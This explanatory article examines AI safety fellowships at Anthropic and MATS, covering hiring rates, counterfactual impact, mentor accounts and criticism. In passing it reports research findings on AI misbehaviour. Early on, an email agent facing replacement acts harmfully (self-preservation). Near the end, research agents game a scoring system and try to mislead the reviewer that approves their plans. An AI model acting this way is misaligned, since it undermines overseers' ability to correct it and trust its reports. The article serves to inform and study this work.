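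Li and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the specification and the reasons behind it. In a toy experiment, two copies of a model trained on different documents and then on the same examples about cheese. Because the documents differed, one copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American political positions.

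They then tested the method on the scenario where a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour for two open-weight models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The combined method was clearly better at this scale, but with many more examples, ordinary training on reasoning caught up with it on Qwen3-32B. Both methods then brought misbehaviour close to zero, so the test was too easy to show whether the extra stage still helped. Li and colleagues also found that models behaved better in new situations when a specification's rules were explained or split into more detailed ones.

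Li and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic has used the method on Claude. Three days after their post, the company published *Teaching Claude Why*, which studies the same general problem and has the same three advisers among its authors. The advisers could easily have carried ideas between the two projects, but the overlap doesn't show in which direction.

### Subliminal learning and circuit tracing

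Two better-known projects have had a less visible effect inside the lab. One is the subliminal learning study, in which a student model picked up a teacher model's preference for owls from data the teacher generated. Anthropic reports that misalignment can spread in the same way and that rigorous filtering of the data doesn't stop it. The transfer occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model.

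That condition matters to any developer that trains new models on the output of closely related ones. Checking the text for harmful content might not be enough, because the trait can pass through text that looks harmless. The developer would also need to know whether the model that generated the text was misaligned. However, Anthropic presents the work as a research finding and doesn't mention a change to how it trains Claude in its descriptions of the project.

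The other project is Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski's set of open-source tools for making attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features influence one another and the final output. If a model is asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for instance, the graph might show a feature for France linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris. A researcher could weaken that feature and see whether the answer changes.

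The graphs show only part of what the model does, but anyone can now make and annotate them for supported models. The project's main documented use is therefore outside the company. Anthropic benefits if other researchers improve its preferred methods or find flaws in them, but a publication count doesn't measure that benefit.

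## Hiring figures and what happens to participants afterwards

More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows have taken full-time jobs at the company. About 80 per cent of MATS alumni work on AI safety, but MATS gives no usable figure for how many are at frontier labs. Nobody has established how many of these people would have found the same jobs without a fellowship.

### What a lab learns from a fellowship

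An Anthropic fellow works 40 hours a week for four months, or nearly 700 hours in total. By the end, the mentor knows how the fellow chooses the next experiment after one fails, whether their surprising results hold up when rechecked, and whether they finish what they start. An interview takes a few hours at most, and the interviewer usually sets the problems, so a candidate can prepare for them.

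MATS interviewed hiring managers and others in late 2025 and found that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, counted for more in hiring decisions than interviews, credentials or publications. Supervisors are in short supply, so organisations can't spare months of supervision for someone who turns out to need constant help.

Some organisations told MATS that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. A fellow with a good mentor and a well-chosen project may look more independent than they are. Fellows also work mainly on external infrastructure, so the mentor learns little about how they would cope with the lab's own code. According to MATS, labs mostly use their existing engineers to fill jobs that involve building safety measures into products, so a fellowship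 is a better trial for a research job than for an engineering one.

Some organisations suggested four-week trials purely for hiring. They thought these could screen four or five times as many people but would sacrifice the research. Anthropic's 2025 fellowship was a compromise. It lasted about two months, and fellows could stay for four more depending on their progress and performance, according to a copy of that year's job advertisement.

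This longer trial costs Anthropic about $125,000 per fellow in stipend and compute at 2026 rates. If 35 per cent of fellows join, Anthropic spends about $357,000 for each new employee, before counting mentors' time. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd estimates that a junior software engineer at a frontier lab earns around $350,000 a year. Each hire therefore costs Anthropic roughly a junior engineer's annual pay, though it also gets research from the fellows who leave.

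Fellows use the time to find out whether they like the work. They learn what it's like to spend weeks on a question that may have no answer, and whether they get on with the people in the field. But they learn less about the job than the lab learns about them, since they don't attend internal meetings or work on a model release. More research experience doesn't always settle the question either. At the end of MATS's spring 2024 extension, between 30 and 50 per cent of the 16 fellows who answered a survey still wondered whether research roles suited them.

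### Anthropic's conversion rate

Anthropic has published three figures for how many fellows it hires.

| Date | Whom the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First cohort | 40% joined full time |
| January 2026 | "Previous cohorts" | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| By July 2026, still current in November | "Past cohorts" | Over 35% joined to work full time on AI safety |

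The December figure comes from a post by Anthropic on X, as reported in Blockchain News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship*. It probably represents very few people. Anthropic planned its pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and 40 per cent of that would be four to six people. With 15 fellows, two decisions going the other way would have changed the rate by 13 percentage points.

In its job description for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic switched from counting fellows who joined to counting those who "received a full-time offer". Some fellows turn offers down to finish a doctorate, start an organisation or work somewhere else, so the offer rate is normally higher than the joining rate. If Anthropic made offers to 42 of 100 fellows and 36 accepted, it could truthfully advertise that over 40 per cent received an offer or that over 35 per cent joined. The two latest figures are therefore compatible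 with no change in hiring.

The latest figure also has a narrower definition. Anthropic writes that over 35 per cent of past fellows joined "to work full-time on AI safety", which may leave out fellows who took other jobs at the company.

If the rate did fall, the fellowship's growth is a likely reason. It went from a small pilot to more than 200 participants in under two years, growing faster than Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which Kidd said around the start of 2026 was tripling every year. Later cohorts may also include people who finished too recently to have completed the hiring process, and fellows in newer subjects for which Anthropic has fewer vacancies.

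The rate is slightly lower than the pilot's but represents many more hires. If 150 of the 200 fellows had finished when Anthropic calculated the figure, at least 53 joined the company, compared with about five from the pilot. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows move into safety work at other organisations, but gives no number.

### What MATS alumni do

The share of alumni that MATS reports as working in the field has barely changed in years. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent had co-founded an organisation or research team in the field. On the podcast, Kidd gave the same 80 per cent figure for 446 fellows. He first said that the 80 per cent had permanent jobs, then added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants.

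Richards's summary of MATS's 2024 alumni survey reports that 49 per cent of the 72 respondents were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping untrusted models from doing harm), and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only one respondent worked on making AI more capable. If independent researchers made up the same proportion of the current 80 per cent, only about half of all alumni would have a job at a safety organisation or lab. The proportion of independent researchers may have fallen since 2024, because the field now has more employers.

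The share at frontier labs is harder to find. In its 2025 call for applicants, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". That total includes alumni at a government institute, a think tank and several nonprofits.

MATS's most detailed recent data on alumni is a table in its survey from the third quarter of 2025. The table has a column headed "frontier lab", but this can't be the share employed at labs. Its values range from 50 to 100 per cent by cohort and average 81 per cent of 106 alumni when weighted by cohort size. Most of the same people also count as working at an AI safety organisation, and the column gives 100 per cent for the latest cohort, many of whom were probably still in the MATS extension. The published analysis doesn't define the category, so the figure is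 best ignored.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count, Christopher Clay examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. He found that around 80 per cent still worked in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, which supports the general picture but not a high lab share. He calls the results directional, because he included only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn and judged by eye what counted as safety work. In reply to a reader, he estimated that 4.5 per cent, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams, but he didn't give a number for the safety teams.

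Clay's data also include 33 MATS alumni who had done another fellowship beforehand and 15 who did one afterwards. Two programmes can therefore count the same person as a success, as when someone goes from MATS to the Anthropic fellowship and then to a job at Anthropic.

### The spring 2024 extension

Fellows who stayed with MATS for an extension from April to July 2024 had the least encouraging results. They had already completed the winter programme, whose mentors thought 41 per cent of fellows could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. About five months after the extension, MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 participants and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and had done so.

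Several had tried to join a lab. One person did, in a technical role outside safety, and at least one other who had tried was unemployed. Of the 18, 61 per cent were working full time on AI safety and 22 per cent were doing some safety-related work. A third were independent researchers and 22 per cent were pursuing a doctorate. Three had not found work.

About 75 per cent of the cohort published results in some form, so most had research to show employers. But in the survey at the end of the extension, most respondents worried about their technical readiness, including top labs' requirements for three to five years of engineering experience. Visas were another common obstacle for people outside the United States.

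Five months may have been too short a wait. MATS quotes Sara Price praising the extension, and she appears to be the Sara Price Anthropic later listed as a possible mentor for 2026. At least one member of the group therefore seems to have reached a lab, though it isn't clear whether she was aiming for one in 2024. The labs' safety teams have also grown since then, and Anthropic now has a fellowship that leads directly to its hiring process. The result is good evidence that a MATS place did not quickly lead to a lab job in 2024, but weaker evidence about fellows today.

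In MATS's survey, about 43 per cent of the 16 respondents named an existing safety organisation as their first choice, a category that included labs and other employers. This doesn't quite establish MATS's claim that most of the fellows aimed for a frontier lab, so the number who tried and failed to join one may have been small.

### Individual mentors' records

Neel Nanda's record is unusual because it includes the total number of people he mentored. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, the interviewer said that Nanda had mentored about 50 people over four years and that he thought seven of them (about 14 per cent) were doing important work at frontier AI companies. Several others were in government or regulatory roles.

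Nanda was still supervising about 16 fellows at the time, and they had not yet had a chance to move on. If the 50 includes all of them, the rate among those who had left is 7 out of about 34, or about 21 per cent. Both this and the 14 per cent for all 50 are well below Anthropic's 35 per cent. Nanda supervises through an independent programme whose fellows have many other places to go, while Anthropic looks for fellows who would be interested in working there full-time.

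Turner and Cloud list where past participants went. Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud himself, both from MATS's summer 2024 programme, the first intake after the discouraging extension, went to Anthropic. Lisa Thiergart became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Luke Marks accepted work at Redwood Research, and several others joined the Anthropic fellowship.

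The list is part of an appeal to future applicants, and it omits how many people the pair have supervised and what the rest are doing. Two hires would be remarkable out of ten fellows but ordinary out of forty. Mentors have good reason to remember and name the fellows who did well, so such lists show that fellows can be hired this way, but not how often they are.

### Selection and training

A programme can have a high hiring rate for several reasons. It may select people the lab would have hired anyway, or it may train people who weren't ready. It may also let a mentor spot someone the ordinary hiring process would have rejected, even if the fellow's abilities haven't changed.

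Selection is strong. Kidd said MATS accepts around 7 per cent of those who complete the full application, and thought Anthropic's rate was about 2 per cent. People who can win one of those places would often do well elsewhere. Anthropic also prefers people who want to work there, which raises its conversion rate further by removing some applicants who would turn down an offer.

MATS's own data also show signs of selection. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that application information predicted moderately well which fellows would publish afterwards. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the statistical model ranked the one who published higher about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. MATS warns that this result is probably optimistic because it built and tested the model on the same small groups. In two recent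 cohorts, the strongest predictor was the applicant's publication record before MATS.

Applications only weakly predict mentors' later opinions of fellows, so a lab seems to learn something from the months of supervision. One fellow from the spring 2024 extension said that a safety organisation's decision to hire them "probably only happened because of MATS". Alumni often credit a mentor's reference or a stronger CV, which suggests that the programme helps partly by making good people visible to employers.

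An example with invented numbers illustrates how little a hiring rate reveals. Suppose a programme has 100 fellows and the lab hires 35.

| | Small effect | Large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows the lab hires | 35 | 35 |
| Those it would have hired anyway | 28 | 7 |
| Additional hires because of the programme | 7 | 28 |
| Share of hires due to the programme | 20% | 80% |

The lab could advertise the same 35 per cent in both cases. In the first, most of the fellows it hired were already strong enough to get the job, and the programme mainly delayed their start by four months. In the second, the programme made fellows five times as likely to be hired. Telling the cases apart requires an estimate of the second row, which can't be worked out from the number of successful fellows.

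Even a large effect on fellows might not increase the number of people working on safety. If the lab has 35 vacancies and would have filled them all anyway, each fellow it hires takes the place of another candidate. The lab may get better employees, but the total stays the same. Some of the fellows might otherwise have worked for an independent safety group, which is one reason critics object to labs recruiting this way.

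### Applicants just above and just below the line

The most practical test of a programme's effect would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be almost equally able and motivated, because a slightly different set of reviewers could have reversed the decision. If 35 per cent of the first group later worked at a lab, the programme's effect would be small if 28 per cent of the second group did too, and large if only 7 per cent did.

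In *Breaking Ties*, the economists Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Narita used admission cut-offs and lotteries to estimate the effects of New York City schools. Top-rated schools improved maths scores and graduation rates, but by less than an ordinary statistical comparison of pupils suggested. *Breaking Ties* calls the selection bias in that comparison "egregious" for top-rated schools that choose their pupils. AI safety fellowships also choose their participants, so their raw success rates could easily overstate their effects too.

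No such study of MATS, the Anthropic fellowship or any similar programme appears to exist. MATS has produced 31 analyses of its selection process, but none tracks the later careers of rejected applicants. Clay says the counterfactual is the main open question about his dataset and has asked for help with it. MATS admits in a September job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be". The new analyst is to measure the difference an additional fellow or mentor makes.

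MATS has much of the data it would need to estimate the fellowship's effect. Each stream ranked its finalists for summer 2026, so MATS could compare the last people in each stream to get an offer with the first to miss out. It made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list. An earlier cut-off would be less useful. About 2,200 people applied, and the roughly 600 with the highest scores on the main assessment advanced to the final stage. People just above that cut-off almost never got a place, so comparing them with people just below it would reveal little about the fellowship.

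With the invented hiring rates above, a simple comparison would need about 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the large effect, and about 700 to detect the small one. One summer's waiting list could be enough to reveal the large effect, but detecting the small one would take many cohorts. The result would also apply only to borderline applicants. The strongest fellows may gain less, since a lab is more likely to hire them anyway, or they may gain more if they make better use of their mentor.

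Some rejected applicants will get a place the following year, and others will join Astra or the Anthropic fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26 per cent, said they had applied before. Researchers would have to keep each person in their original group whatever they did next, and record any later fellowship. This would measure the effect of getting an offer at that point, which is smaller than the effect of doing a fellowship compared with never doing one. Researchers could trace careers from public profiles, much as Clay did, but would need to search for every applicant near the cutoff, including those who never mention MATS.

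## First-hand accounts and criticism of the arrangement

Mentors who write about supervising fellows mostly say they enjoy it and that it gets research done, and they mention the drawbacks only in passing. Neel Nanda's joke that he has spent "far too much time" on fellows appears on a MATS page meant to attract more of them. He keeps taking on fellows, which is better evidence of what he thinks than the joke is.

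Supervision also seems to have helped Nanda's own career. The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* includes a chapter on how mentoring nine people at once through MATS helped him. In the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd recalled that Nanda had little mentoring experience and relatively few papers when Kidd first approached him. Kidd now ranks him among the most influential mentors and researchers in the field. Nanda also led a research team at Google DeepMind for part of that time, so mentoring can't be the only reason for his success.

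Someone at Anthropic who was promoting the company's fellowship wrote that they used to think of such programmes mainly as a way to train people, but that the quality of the research had impressed them. They gave the subliminal learning study as an example. In MATS's survey, by contrast, many mentors said they had made less progress on their own research agendas than they had hoped. Anthropic's fellows stay longer, and the writer was trying to attract applicants, which may explain some of the difference.

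All of these people were still involved when they wrote, so their accounts, like the mentor surveys, overrepresent people who like the work.

### Three months as a fellow

One fellow has published a detailed account of Turner and Cloud's Team Shard stream from January to March 2026, when Turner was at Google DeepMind. The fellow estimated that most participants worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and several more at weekends. Other fellows later disagreed, saying these hours were longer than average.

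The main event of the week was a Thursday meeting of just under an hour, where the fellow and a teammate presented their experiments and planned the next ones. The advice was precise and often discouraging, since the fellow could learn from it that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Between meetings the mentors were usually busy and only occasionally free to talk on Slack, so the fellow recommends answering their messages immediately.

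Computing cost more than the fellow had expected. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week for each fellow that winter, and the pair asked for another $3,000. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning spent more than $40,000 each in three months. The fellow had assumed before the programme that a salary could pay for this kind of research, but afterwards thought that serious work needed outside funding.

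Having the money also changed how the fellow worked. The fellow at first left experiments to run overnight, and made much faster progress after switching to shorter runs on more processors. Running 32 processors for half an hour uses the same 16 processor-hours as running two for eight hours, but the result arrives in time to try something else that morning.

The fellow's firmest advice was that newcomers should leave job hunting until the extension, when they would still have an income. Applications and interview preparation can take a day a week, and the fellow thought that day was better spent on the project, because a good paper and a mentor's reference would do more for them. The fellow suspected that without the income from an extension, some people would take the first well-paid job making AI more capable because they had rent to pay. The advice suits the three-quarters of fellows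 who get an extension, but anyone who follows it and doesn't get one finishes with no income and no applications under way.

Conference deadlines also fall outside the twelve-week main programme, and many of the cohort submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, after it had ended. The fellow worked on a submission from home in Cape Town, then moved to London to continue the extension and strengthen the results.

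Some of the most useful help came from other fellows. Twice, the fellow dropped a good idea after learning in conversation that another group was already pursuing it. Someone working alone would probably not have found out until the other group published.

### Depending on one mentor

A fellow's job prospects depend heavily on their mentor's opinion. Employers rely on endorsements from people they trust, and told MATS that ordinary academic references carry little weight because every professor calls their students brilliant. Some employers wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors write vague letters, but could hurt those whose mentors had seen little of their work.

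Mentors differ in ways that applicants can't easily see. In *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* (2023), a participant in that summer's MATS programme describes fellows who lost confidence because they had expected their mentors to give them direction, while the mentors wanted them to find their own. Others wanted more freedom than they got. Some mentors came to the office regularly, while others lived nearby and almost never did. The participant's mentor was on another continent, yet the team got more of its mentor's time than at least a quarter of the other teams did.

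A remote mentor can't see when a fellow is stuck, and a fellow who wants to make a good impression may hide it. The participant regretted treating the mentor as a boss to report to, when the mentor would have been open to a more collaborative relationship.

The participant also warned about professional boundaries, saying that some mentors belong to a Berkeley social scene with wild parties, romances and old grudges, and that some keep it apart from work better than others. The participant made no specific allegation. But a fellow who needs a mentor's reference and endorsement is in a weak position to object, so it helps to have a research manager to talk to as well.

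The participant advises applicants to ask a mentor's previous fellows specific questions. Two mentors replied that applicants could also ask the mentor directly. One of the two, who was new to the role, offered to review code, which senior mentors might be too busy to do. This mentor also had plenty of engineering work to hand out but promised to give it only to fellows who wanted it, since the aim was to help them develop their own ideas.

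Fellows have little job security after the programme ends. In a June 2026 posting, Anthropic wrote that 25 to 50 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. Someone who leaves a permanent job for the fellowship may be looking for work again four months later.

Fellows seem to get credit more reliably than anything else the arrangement offers. They led most of the fellowship papers on Anthropic's blog, and *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025), a notice for Nanda's stream, tells applicants that participants often publish as co-first authors. Publicity about the work can give fellows less credit than the author list does. In August 2026, Anthropic summarised a study led by one of its fellows, Chen Yueh-Han. The summary uses "we" throughout and doesn't mention Chen or the fellowship, although the full report mentions both.

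### Whose questions get asked

Critics complain that labs use fellowships to steer outside research towards their own priorities. Anthropic openly tells applicants that fellows will investigate some of its "highest priority" safety questions. The disagreement is about whether those are the right questions and what happens to the others.

Commenters on Kidd's essay argued about this at length. One critic hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. The critic argued that a programme that measures itself by where its alumni work will drift towards training people for companies that want machine-learning researchers, because those companies have the most money and prestige. The critic also claimed that half the fellows at the end of a MATS programme couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human existence.

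Kidd rejected that claim but accepted much of the description. He agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research and less about strategy, and called this "a feature, not a bug". In his view, the programme has moved from theory towards experiments, and fellows can learn strategy on the job.

They also disagreed about quality. Kidd pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, and said that mentors' ratings had consistently risen. The critic replied that one would expect the rate to fall if the programme were attracting people who mainly wanted the credential. The ratings are inconclusive too, since MATS's later analysis found the averages almost flat. Someone who attended in both 2023 and 2025 remembered fewer outstanding people in the later cohort, but also fewer very weak ones.

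A MATS mentor in the same discussion thought most of the projects at a recent poster session looked shallow. Mentors may want fellows to spend their time thinking, but a fellow's career benefits more from a finished project that employers can judge. This mentor had spent a 2017 internship mostly thinking about AI safety, had produced a few blog posts, and had chosen the latest fellows partly for their willingness to work the same way. An applicant with no technical background found few mentors who offered that kind of fellowship, as most seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis.

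One commenter went further and accused MATS of removing nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people. He called removing them a difficult decision, informed by a committee of experts and by fellows' feedback, and said that one of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow. The commenter confirmed that these were the people he meant, admitted he didn't know the details, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. He still thought it shouldn't leave decisions about research priorities to a committee.

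Defenders of the labs can point out that fellows publish most of their work, so anyone can check, use or ignore it. Lab mentors also see problems that outsiders would have to guess at, such as how an artificial test differs from real use. These are good reasons for fellows to study current models under lab mentors. They don't resolve the concern about new agendas, because publishing this work doesn't help with questions that nobody was free to pursue.

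Lab mentors don't always impose an agenda, however, and a mentor's habits can matter more than their employer. Turner and Cloud both worked at frontier labs, yet their fellows were explicitly encouraged to pursue their own ideas. The fellows spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring, which left only about seven for the project. According to the fellow, most other teams spent at most two weeks choosing a project.

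### Recruits and reputation

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), OpenAI announced its fellowship on April 6, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing".

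Farrow himself pointed out the timing. The Next Web put the announcement in the context of OpenAI's history of dissolving internal teams. OpenAI launched its superalignment team in 2023, promising it 20 per cent of the company's computing power over four years, and dissolved it in May 2024. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Next Web argued that a fellowship directs outsiders towards safety questions at a distance from the company and does not rebuild what OpenAI had internally.

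The timing doesn't prove a motive. OpenAI must have prepared the dates, research areas and application process before that morning, though it could still have chosen when to post. The article's other point is stronger, since fellows without internal access can't do everything a dissolved team did, however good their papers are.

Critics have similarly accused Anthropic's fellowship of safetywashing. In a forum debate, one of its defenders distinguished two meanings of the word and argued that neither applied. In the first, a company advertises safety for publicity while producing fake research, or research by people who hardly care about the largest risks. In the second, it promotes a safety benchmark that mostly measures general ability. The tools and tests that fellows have produced support this defense, since other researchers can use them whatever Anthropic's motives were, though good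 research can still improve a company's image.

The dispute over recruits is harder to settle. Anthropic has always treated hiring as one of the aims of outside collaborations. In its 2025 posting, it told applicants that these collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence" about whom to hire.

The critic from Lightcone thought that growing the field this way mostly moves talented people into the labs, where they are pressured to understate the risks. Another commenter helped with recruiting workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute between 2018 and 2020. This person's clearest effect on any participant was that one left a job outside machine learning a few months later to work on capabilities at OpenAI.

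Kidd replied that he estimated about 2 per cent of MATS alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs and 22 per cent worked on safety at for-profit companies, including firms other than the labs. He conceded that a company that seems a respectable employer today might not seem so later, as had happened with OpenAI.

Anthropic hires a larger share of its own fellows, though it says many others have gone on to safety work elsewhere. Independent groups may lose some candidates to Anthropic, but they have too few people who can supervise beginners to have trained all of these fellows themselves. The loss is clearest when a fellow did not need the training and would otherwise have joined an independent group.

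### Fellowships outside safety

By mid-2026, Anthropic's fellowship programme no longer focused exclusively on safety, as Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* noted. Only two of the five tracks in Anthropic's June posting were for safety and security. By September, USC Viterbi was listing the economics track under the Anthropic Institute's name.

Anthropic said it was expanding the fellowship across its teams because the safety programme had succeeded. It expected the tracks to require similar skills. It asks applicants which tracks they prefer but considers them for all tracks by default.

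Work in the reinforcement learning track can be far from alignment. Fellows may build environments, which are simulated tasks with a score, to make Claude more capable in a subject they know well. They may also build environments for safety tasks or study how models generalise. Anthropic calls some of the projects "capabilities-focused". It supports the fellows on those projects directly, not through Constellation, and plans to separate the applications.

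Anthropic also changed who it was looking for. In January 2026, it wanted people motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and keen to move into safety research. In its June posting, it asked for people who want AI to be safe and beneficial for society and are keen to move into "empirical AI research".

Two other fellowships openly aim to improve Claude. From June to September 2026, the Anthropic STEM Fellows Program brought scientists and engineers into the San Francisco office to find and fix gaps in Claude's abilities. Anthropic presented this as a step towards "an AI scientist" that could speed up research. These fellows could use internal evaluation tools, whereas safety fellows work mainly with resources available outside the company.

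NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* (2026) reports that the next STEM cohort will start in January 2027, alongside a new Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship for philosophers, economists, lawyers and others. Both pay between $100,000 and $167,000 for about four months. At the 2026 rate, a safety fellow would receive roughly $64,000 in that time. The difference partly reflects seniority, since the new STEM fellowship requires a doctorate and several years of experience.

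Some of this work arguably counts as safety. In the discussion of Kidd's essay, one commenter argued that good training environments could make models lie less and break fewer security rules, which would make serious misbehaviour easier to spot. The Lightcone critic expected most such environments to become ordinary training data for more capable models. They were arguing about start-ups that sell environments to labs, but the same question applies to fellows who build them. Readers can't tell from the track name alone whether a fellow's work counts as safety, and a count of fellows is even less informative.

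### AI agents as junior collaborators

Fellows let a mentor pursue more ideas than one person has time for, and AI agents now offer something similar. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), which was partly done through Anthropic's fellowship, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far more exciting research directions than people to work on them. Their agents beat human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

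A larger test followed in August, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper's first version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared what they had learned.

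A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A model that rises from 40 to 70 per cent has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which rewards progress on all of them. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another gives a mean of 40 per cent, and a method that fails to improve the result on even one benchmark gets a mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

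The leading method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

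Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have done better. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Against the best human proposal, the agents' lead was only about 20 per cent.

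In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets performed about equally well. So on a problem with good benchmarks, agents may not need a fellow to run the experiments or a mentor to suggest the idea. They still rely on earlier human research, which they read in both sets of runs.

The agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost at about $4 per agent per hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 before processor time, a quarter of what Anthropic pays a fellow for a week.

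However, the agents need supervision too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. The Team Shard fellow, who used slightly older Claude models, had similar trouble. When asked to set up a blind comparison of two datasets, Claude would put the name of the hidden behaviour in the file name. The fellow could keep track of two agents on separate experiments, but with four, every experiment had a serious logical flaw.

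In interviews that MATS held in late 2025, technical organisations still wanted what MATS calls "iterators", people who run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. They expected to need fewer junior people for that work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Most expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and it hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 forecasts held up.

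A mentor who takes fellows mainly to get experiments done may soon prefer agents, at least for problems with reliable benchmarks. But employers say they lack people who can choose a question or supervise others, and agents don't become such colleagues. Training these people still takes a mentor's time, and may become harder if agents take over the routine experiments from which beginners learn. Chen's own project suggests that fellows might instead choose the problems, build the tests and work out when the agents were cheating.
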